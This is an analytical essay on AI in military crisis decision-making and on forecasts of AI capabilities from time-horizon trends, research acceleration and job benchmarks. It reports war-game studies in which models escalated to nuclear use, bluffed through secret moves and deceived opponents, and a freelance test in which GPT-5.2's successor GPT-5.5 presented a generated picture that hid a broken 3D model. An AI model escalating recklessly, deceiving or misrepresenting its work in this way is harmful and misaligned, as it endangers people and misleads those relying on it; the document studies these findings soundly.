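No government is known to have let a language model manage a crisis, so researchers use war games to study how models might behave in one. Two 2024 studies did this with models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play all eight invented countries in a 14-day simulation. Most models escalated, often suddenly and with no clear pattern, and some built up arms. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China game and found that the models could be more aggressive.

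In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models led rival nuclear powers in each of 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move and then secretly chose what to do, so it could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

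The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
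| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column reflects very few cases, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, whereas GPT-5.2 reached it when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

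Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Each described a crisis and asked the model to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of 76 scenarios five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

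A model that recommends nuclear use in 2% of single answers may seem incompatible with one that uses nuclear weapons in most of its games. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference is simple arithmetic, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. With a 2% chance on each turn, independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

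The chance would have to be about 6% per turn to reach GPT-5.2's 64%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the game, in which an opponent keeps escalating and earlier moves limit later choices.

The main objection to all these studies is that games differ from real crises, in which people can die. Each of Payne's games had a winner, so a model trying to win had little reason to make a concession, whereas a real leader may accept an embarrassing compromise to avoid a war. Payne also gave the leaders personalities and told the models that one of them was unpredictable, so a model that behaved recklessly in that role may just have been following its instructions. Jensen and colleagues say that their questions do not approximate real use, since a real adviser could suggest private talks or ask for more information. Neither study included human players, so neither can show whether people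 would have done better.

These objections cast more doubt on the escalation rates than on the evidence of instability. Giving different advice when asked the same question again is a problem in any adviser, whether or not the crisis is real. The advice also changed with the country. Averaged across the models, it included a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when the model was advising North Korea, but 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. But a model that predicts reckless behaviour from North Korea by default could mislead an American president who asks what North Korea will do next.

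### What is known about recent wars

Militaries used AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026, but there is very little public evidence on whether it improved their decisions. A commentary on Ubirata Online says armed forces have used AI in real operations in Iran, Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela. It says AI tools in Iran summarised intelligence and helped to rank targets and plan strikes. *US Military Reportedly Used Claude AI*, a summary of press reports by the security company Xcitium, describes similar uses of Anthropic's model, which reportedly continued after an attempt to cut it off. Both accounts are second-hand, and Xcitium notes that the workflows, inputs and human oversight remain undisclosed.

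To show that AI made better decisions than people, someone would need to know what it recommended, what officers did with the advice, what happened, and how often staff without AI got similar cases right. No military has published all of this for any of these wars. A large number of targets struck would not be enough, since it measures speed rather than whether the targets were the right ones.

Accounts of Israel's use of AI in Gaza conflict. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking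 intelligence.

There is better evidence from Ukraine for a much narrower skill, keeping a drone on a target its pilot has already chosen. Radio jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot just before impact, so some drones carry software that stays locked on the target and steers when the pilot can't. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The software does not assess whether the target is worth hitting or who is standing next to it.

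### Whether speed forces delegation

Many people who expect AI to take over military decisions argue that armed forces will have no choice. The argument has four premises:

1. Some decisions in war must come faster than people can make them.
2. AI can make those decisions well enough.
3. A force that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't.
4. Rivals will delegate decisions to AI, whatever they promise.

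If all four are true, any country that wants to win has to delegate too. Henley's report on MASH opens with a version of this thinking, that American forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary".

Missile defence requires speed because a crew may have only a minute or so to act. The need is often much weaker elsewhere. If a bombing mission takes six hours, cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one saves only 5% of the total time. But those 18 minutes could determine whether the mission succeeds if the target is a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in a quarter of an hour. The argument from speed therefore supports delegating only certain urgent military decisions to AI.

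Whether AI decides well enough depends partly on how much it has to learn from, and war offers little clear feedback and few similar cases. Heron's dogfighting program trained on at least 4 billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The main academic database of international crises has about 500 cases since 1918, and none is a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. A simulator could generate millions more, but its designers would have to decide in advance how the enemy behaves, which is what a commander most needs to find out. Data is less scarce for recognising targets. The Ukrainian system OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone video by late 2024, according to its founder.

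An enemy can also exploit a machine's habits. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack instead. People fall for this kind of trick too, but an enemy that obtains the same model can try thousands of deceptions in private until one works, which it can't do with a human general. Speed makes this worse, because the deceived side acts before anyone has time to become suspicious.

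In a crisis, delay can be more valuable than speed, although the third premise assumes that a faster decision is an advantage. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites, but Kennedy took almost a week and then announced a blockade instead. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons. An adviser that recommended the best-looking option within eight seconds might well have recommended the air strike.

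Delay is risky too, because a country that waits may lose weapons or territory. But if both sides automate their responses, each loses the chance to discover that the other's move was an accident. They could then escalate as quickly as the trading programs did in the flash crash, with no equivalent of an exchange to pause them. Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and the opponent had no way to tell them from deliberate attacks.

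Rivals' intentions are hard to establish. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, while the United States does not. Yet Jensen and colleagues note that China and Russia, like the United States, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily verify these pledges, because software that gives advice may look much like software that gives orders.

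Even if all four premises held, someone would still have to be accountable for the result. The law of war requires people and states to distinguish soldiers from civilians when they attack, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, so if software kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no one to convict, although the state may still owe compensation.

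The law does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a commander to switch on a ship's automatic gun at sea, where almost anything flying at the ship at high speed is a missile. Switching on a system that chooses targets in a city would be much harder to justify, because nobody could predict whom it would hit.

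Officers who run these experiments say that people will keep the final decision. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose unit hosts DASH, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". He also said that options were arriving "faster and faster". Human approval means little if the human has no time to disagree. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target can check a name or a location, but can't look for evidence that the software missed.

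## The argument from measured trends

The best evidence that AI will soon match people at every mental task comes from how fast its measured abilities have grown. A single test shows what a model can do now. Tests repeated over several years show a trend, and anyone can extend a trend to a date. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals.
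2. This growth will continue for at least a few more years.
3. The tests are a fair sample of mental work in general.
4. AI now speeds up AI research, so growth is more likely to speed up than to slow down.

If all this is true, AI will be able to do month-long projects in 2027 and year-long ones in 2028, and few jobs done at a computer include a task that takes longer than a year. The argument doesn't cover physical work, and it supports the claim about superhuman decisions only where a decision resembles the tasks in the tests.

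### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that people usually have in mind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains the method that METR used until the spring of 2026. METR wrote 228 tasks, nearly all in software, each with instructions and a program to score the result. It then timed software engineers on the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

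Each model then tried the tasks, several times each. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to this decline:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number a reflects how able the model is, and b reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5.

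For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length, so the model would still complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks. A model can therefore succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, because METR ignores the time the AI takes.

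In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 110 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put earlier doubling times at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

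### Extending the trend

If nothing changes, the wait for any longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27 hours)

A working month of 167 hours is about six times the present horizon. Reaching it takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

The wait nearly doubles if horizons go back to doubling every seven months, their average rate from 2019 to 2025. It also grows if the work requires a success rate above 50%. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would now be 2.7 hours and would need 3.3 more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach the same target.

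| Doubling time | Success required | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 22 months (autumn 2028) |
| 3.6 months | 80% | 21 months (late summer 2028) | 34 months (autumn 2029) |
| 7 months | 50% | 18 months (mid-2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 7 months | 80% | 42 months (spring 2030) | 67 months (mid-2032) |

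The latest date for the working year in any row is less than four years after the earliest. If the curve for Opus 4.6 holds at its far end, requiring 99% success adds about 40 months to the date in the first row, moving it to early 2032.

Knowing when AI will reach a long time horizon isn't enough to predict when it will be able to do everything. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when there will be an Automated Coder, their term for AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. They admit that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough for that, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling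 every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This method makes the target clearer, but not the starting point. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. With the other two guesses unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and a starting uplift of 4 gives 13 months.

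### Weaknesses in the measurement

Hours are a convenient unit, but an exponential rise in hours might not be an exponential rise in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units, so claims that it is "improving exponentially" have no clear meaning. Nguyen and Fithian found, for example, that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

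Defenders of the trend can reply that the forecast is about hours, so it doesn't need a scale of ability. Whether AI can complete a task that takes a person a month is a clear question however ability is measured. Nguyen and Fithian also found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. But their data included few very long tasks, and the step from 27 hours to 167 hours might be harder than the steps before it.

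The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even an error of that size would shift the dates in the table's first row by only about four months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to better engineers, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

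Measurement gets harder as the tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the test. This makes the recent trend hard to read. METR's estimates for February and November come from different sets of tasks, so the apparent sharp slowdown between them, from 12 hours to 27 in nine months, may be misleading. Counting back from 27 hours at METR's November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months gives about 5 hours for February, just below the bottom of that interval. Either the 12-hour estimate was much too high or growth this year has been slower than the November rate.

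Month-long tasks will be even harder to measure. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work, or more than eight working years. Year-long tasks would take 100 working years, and during the year the engineers spent on them, the horizon would grow tenfold at the present rate. METR could rely on experts' estimates, as it already does for some tasks, but errors in those estimates would directly affect the trend. The dates in the table could pass without anyone being able to tell whether AI had met them.

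Growth could also level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. This curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the paper concedes that the comparison isn't rigorous, because the S-curve has more adjustable numbers. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data alone can't show whether growth will level off, and a sceptic needs some other reason to expect it to slow soon.

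### Compute, money and data

The most obvious reason is a shortage of computing power, or compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that a model's horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. It also assumes that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that the growth of horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do horizons, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 7.2 months.

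To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The slowdown delayed the projected arrival of a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80%.

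The best reply is that horizons have grown faster than that forecast predicted, since it started from a seven-month doubling time. At the present rate, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 could still delay a horizon of one working year, and would delay 80% success even more. Some evidence also counts against the theory itself, which assumes that extra research labour, human or artificial, doesn't speed up progress. METR studied Anthropic and was confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

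*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The forecast was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

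AI companies and their investors also have to pay for the compute. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. That rate can't last long, since three years of it would multiply revenue by 512. But the boldest extrapolation needs less than two more years of rapid growth, and investors can fund part of that growth in advance.

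Data could run short too. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, because a model that practises programming produces its own examples and a computer can check which ones work. It helps much less when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, so a data shortage threatens progress in strategy or literature more than in programming.

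### From software to other work

The trend is strongest in the kind of work that METR tests. METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and its chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who treat the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

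METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best reply to this objection is that models are improving at such tasks too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a year earlier METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar", but it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

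A move from clearly below to borderline is progress, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Anyone who applies the 3.6-month figure to management or law assumes that AI will improve as fast in those fields as in programming, perhaps after a delay. OpenAI's agents, for example, do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

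### AI that speeds up AI research

The other reason to expect a near date is that AI has started to help build its successors. The best outside evidence of this is the METR report that changed so many forecasts in November 2026. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

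The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

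METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the same figure that Lifland and colleagues reach. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts for future models and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the report that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic redacted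 the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a sceptic would most want to see.

Anthropic's own statement to investors gives METR's conclusion some support. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed that threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has probably met it already.

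A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra explains why:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more compute. If each used to contribute half and only algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
- Better algorithms need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range becomes 4 to 9.
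- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's estimate. With equal contributions and before allowing for harder ideas, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies an uplift of about 2.6, while its high figure of 3 implies 25. An uplift of 10 would also be surprising because Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers about twice as fast, and programming is the part of research where AI helps most. Either uplift rose enormously within months, or the August estimate was far too low for Anthropic, or METR's figure is too high.

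Faster programming alone can't make research ten times faster. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 23 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. METR (2026) worked through this problem in a July note on Anthropic's researchers, whose code output had risen eightfold. If the rest of research can't easily use more code, that rise implies that coding had become at least 23 times faster and that researchers were spending the time they saved on other bottlenecks. For the feedback loop to keep getting stronger, AI must also speed up the other parts of research, such as choosing which experiments to run.

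Each discovery in such a loop makes the next one harder, but better AI also speeds up the search, so the loop could slow down or speed up depending on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. Five doublings would take about 40 months if each one took 20% less time than the one before, and about 98 months if each took 25% longer. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw.

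A shortage of compute could weaken the loop even if ideas don't run out, because experiments need chips. In Cotra's simple model, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra compute still makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. The gain could be much smaller if most experiments need a fixed amount of compute. The best reply is that AI can also help to design smaller experiments and drop bad ideas earlier, so researchers learn more from the same chips.

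The dates in the table require only that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, not that the loop gets faster. That pace already includes the help researchers get from AI today. By Cotra's reasoning, though, that help has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady, because each improvement takes more work than the last and the number of human researchers isn't growing any faster than before.

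## The gap between test results and whole jobs

The argument from measured trends depends on the tests being a fair sample of mental work, but AI's scores now vary enormously from one test to another. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Yet when researchers gave AI agents real freelance projects in the summer of 2026, the best agent did only 15.8% of them as well as a professional. That agent ran on an older model, Claude Fable 5, but a few months of progress are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

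### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid online work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 of the 550 finished projects collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound editing. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

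When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The first figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but it covered only the 218 projects the model had attempted when the American government restricted access to it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Fable 5 would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

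Better testing conditions explain part of the rise. The agents of 2025 could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the money ran out. A company using AI for real work would make these changes too, but they mean the models themselves improved less than the scores did.

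One failure shows why the reviewers have to be people. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model that should have produced the picture was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human reviewers about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human reviewers, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, more than twice the human reviewers' score, though it still ranked the models correctly. A test marked by AI may therefore identify the best model but greatly overstate how good that model is.

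An AI could score 100% on the test and still be unable to do all of a freelancer's job. The researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Freelancers often have to find out what a client wants before they can write a brief like the ones in the test.

### Office documents

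Models do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid occupations done mainly on computers, and the answers are usually documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Patwardhan (2026) reported in *GDPval* that the best models of 2025 were approaching the quality of experts' work.

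The same model can do well on one test of professional work and very poorly on another. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index it completed 2.5% of projects. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the difference probably comes from the kind of work. A language model can produce a report directly as text, but to make an animation or a 3D model it has to operate several programs and detect visual errors in the result.

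The newest GDPval results no longer include a human comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, from a firm that tests AI models, rates models against one another on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, against a fixed 1,600 for the cheaper model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the usual Elo formula, its work would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's:

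1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−266 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.82

This says nothing about how often Opus 5.5 would beat an accountant.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, covers both tests and a third. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that even very high scores would not show that AI can do whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A test supplies the right spreadsheet, while an analyst in an office may have to ask three colleagues which version of the sales figures is correct.

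### Gradual or sudden gains

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up American occupations, kept those on which a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time, and tested 41 models on 6,648 of them. (An earlier version gave a figure of more than 10,000 tasks, which described the wider project.) People with experience of each job rated the answers as a manager might. Averaged over all the models, 60% of answers were usable without changes, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

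Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI masters tasks suddenly or gradually. In what they call a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success climbs steadily on short and long tasks alike. The answer depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It falls steeply on METR's software tasks and gently on the MIT tasks. The table uses the slopes that Mertens and colleagues estimated for each, starting from a task that a model completes 60% of the time.

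| | METR's software tasks | MIT's job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's success on a task ten times as long | 34% | 53% |
| Success on the original task, once newer models manage 60% on tasks ten times as long | 82% | 66% |

The second row matters for extending the trend in time horizons. A tenfold increase is a large improvement in software, but on ordinary job tasks it adds only six successes per hundred attempts. On the MIT tasks, horizons doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest rate, but failure rates took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

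The Remote Labor Index provides similar evidence. Its agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones, and if anything did slightly better. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. So outside software, a forecast of when AI will be able to do month-long projects is of little use for predicting which projects those will be.

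Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute MIT tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to produce usable answers 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the length of the task. At those rates, a model would have only an 8% to 54% chance of completing 20 tasks in a row without a failure. They call the projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But they tested no model newer than summer 2025, and METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic, at least on well-specified tasks, so models may exceed it.

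The test also made the work easier than it would be in an office. Each question contained all the information needed, and the models did not have to open files, use software or deal with other people. But they had to answer in 700 words or fewer, which may have lowered their success rate on bigger tasks. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs had the highest success rate, at 69%, but the test covered the written part of those jobs and not the repairs. Legal work had the lowest, at just under 50%.

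### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, removes some of this artificiality by estimating how often agents complete tasks that OpenAI's own researchers wanted done, without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%.

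Success rates on individual tasks vary widely around these averages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, on two digital tasks at the same company, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring may be easier because a failing run tends to show up in the numbers, whereas the code for running a model has to be fast and correct on many chips at once. Someone who split their time equally between the two tasks could hand over about half the work, but would still need to be good at writing the code.

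These results also show how much better AI can do on tests than at work. By METR's measure, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models complete half of 27-hour tasks, but at work OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Going from 3 hours to 27 takes 3.2 doublings, so at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be about a year behind the tests if it improves as fast. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't count a task as unaided if someone stepped in, even if the agent might have managed alone.

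OpenAI warned that the rise since March may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The rise could also understate progress, if researchers have started to give agents harder work. The researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

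On Anthropic's looser measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure, which is a weakness because the Remote Labor Index's automated judge gave overly generous scores.

### How fast the gap is closing

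The best counterargument is that all these shortfalls are shrinking quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in eight or nine months. The table projects odds because they can keep doubling, whereas a success rate stops at 100%. It shows when each measure would reach 90% and 99% success if its odds kept growing at the same rate.

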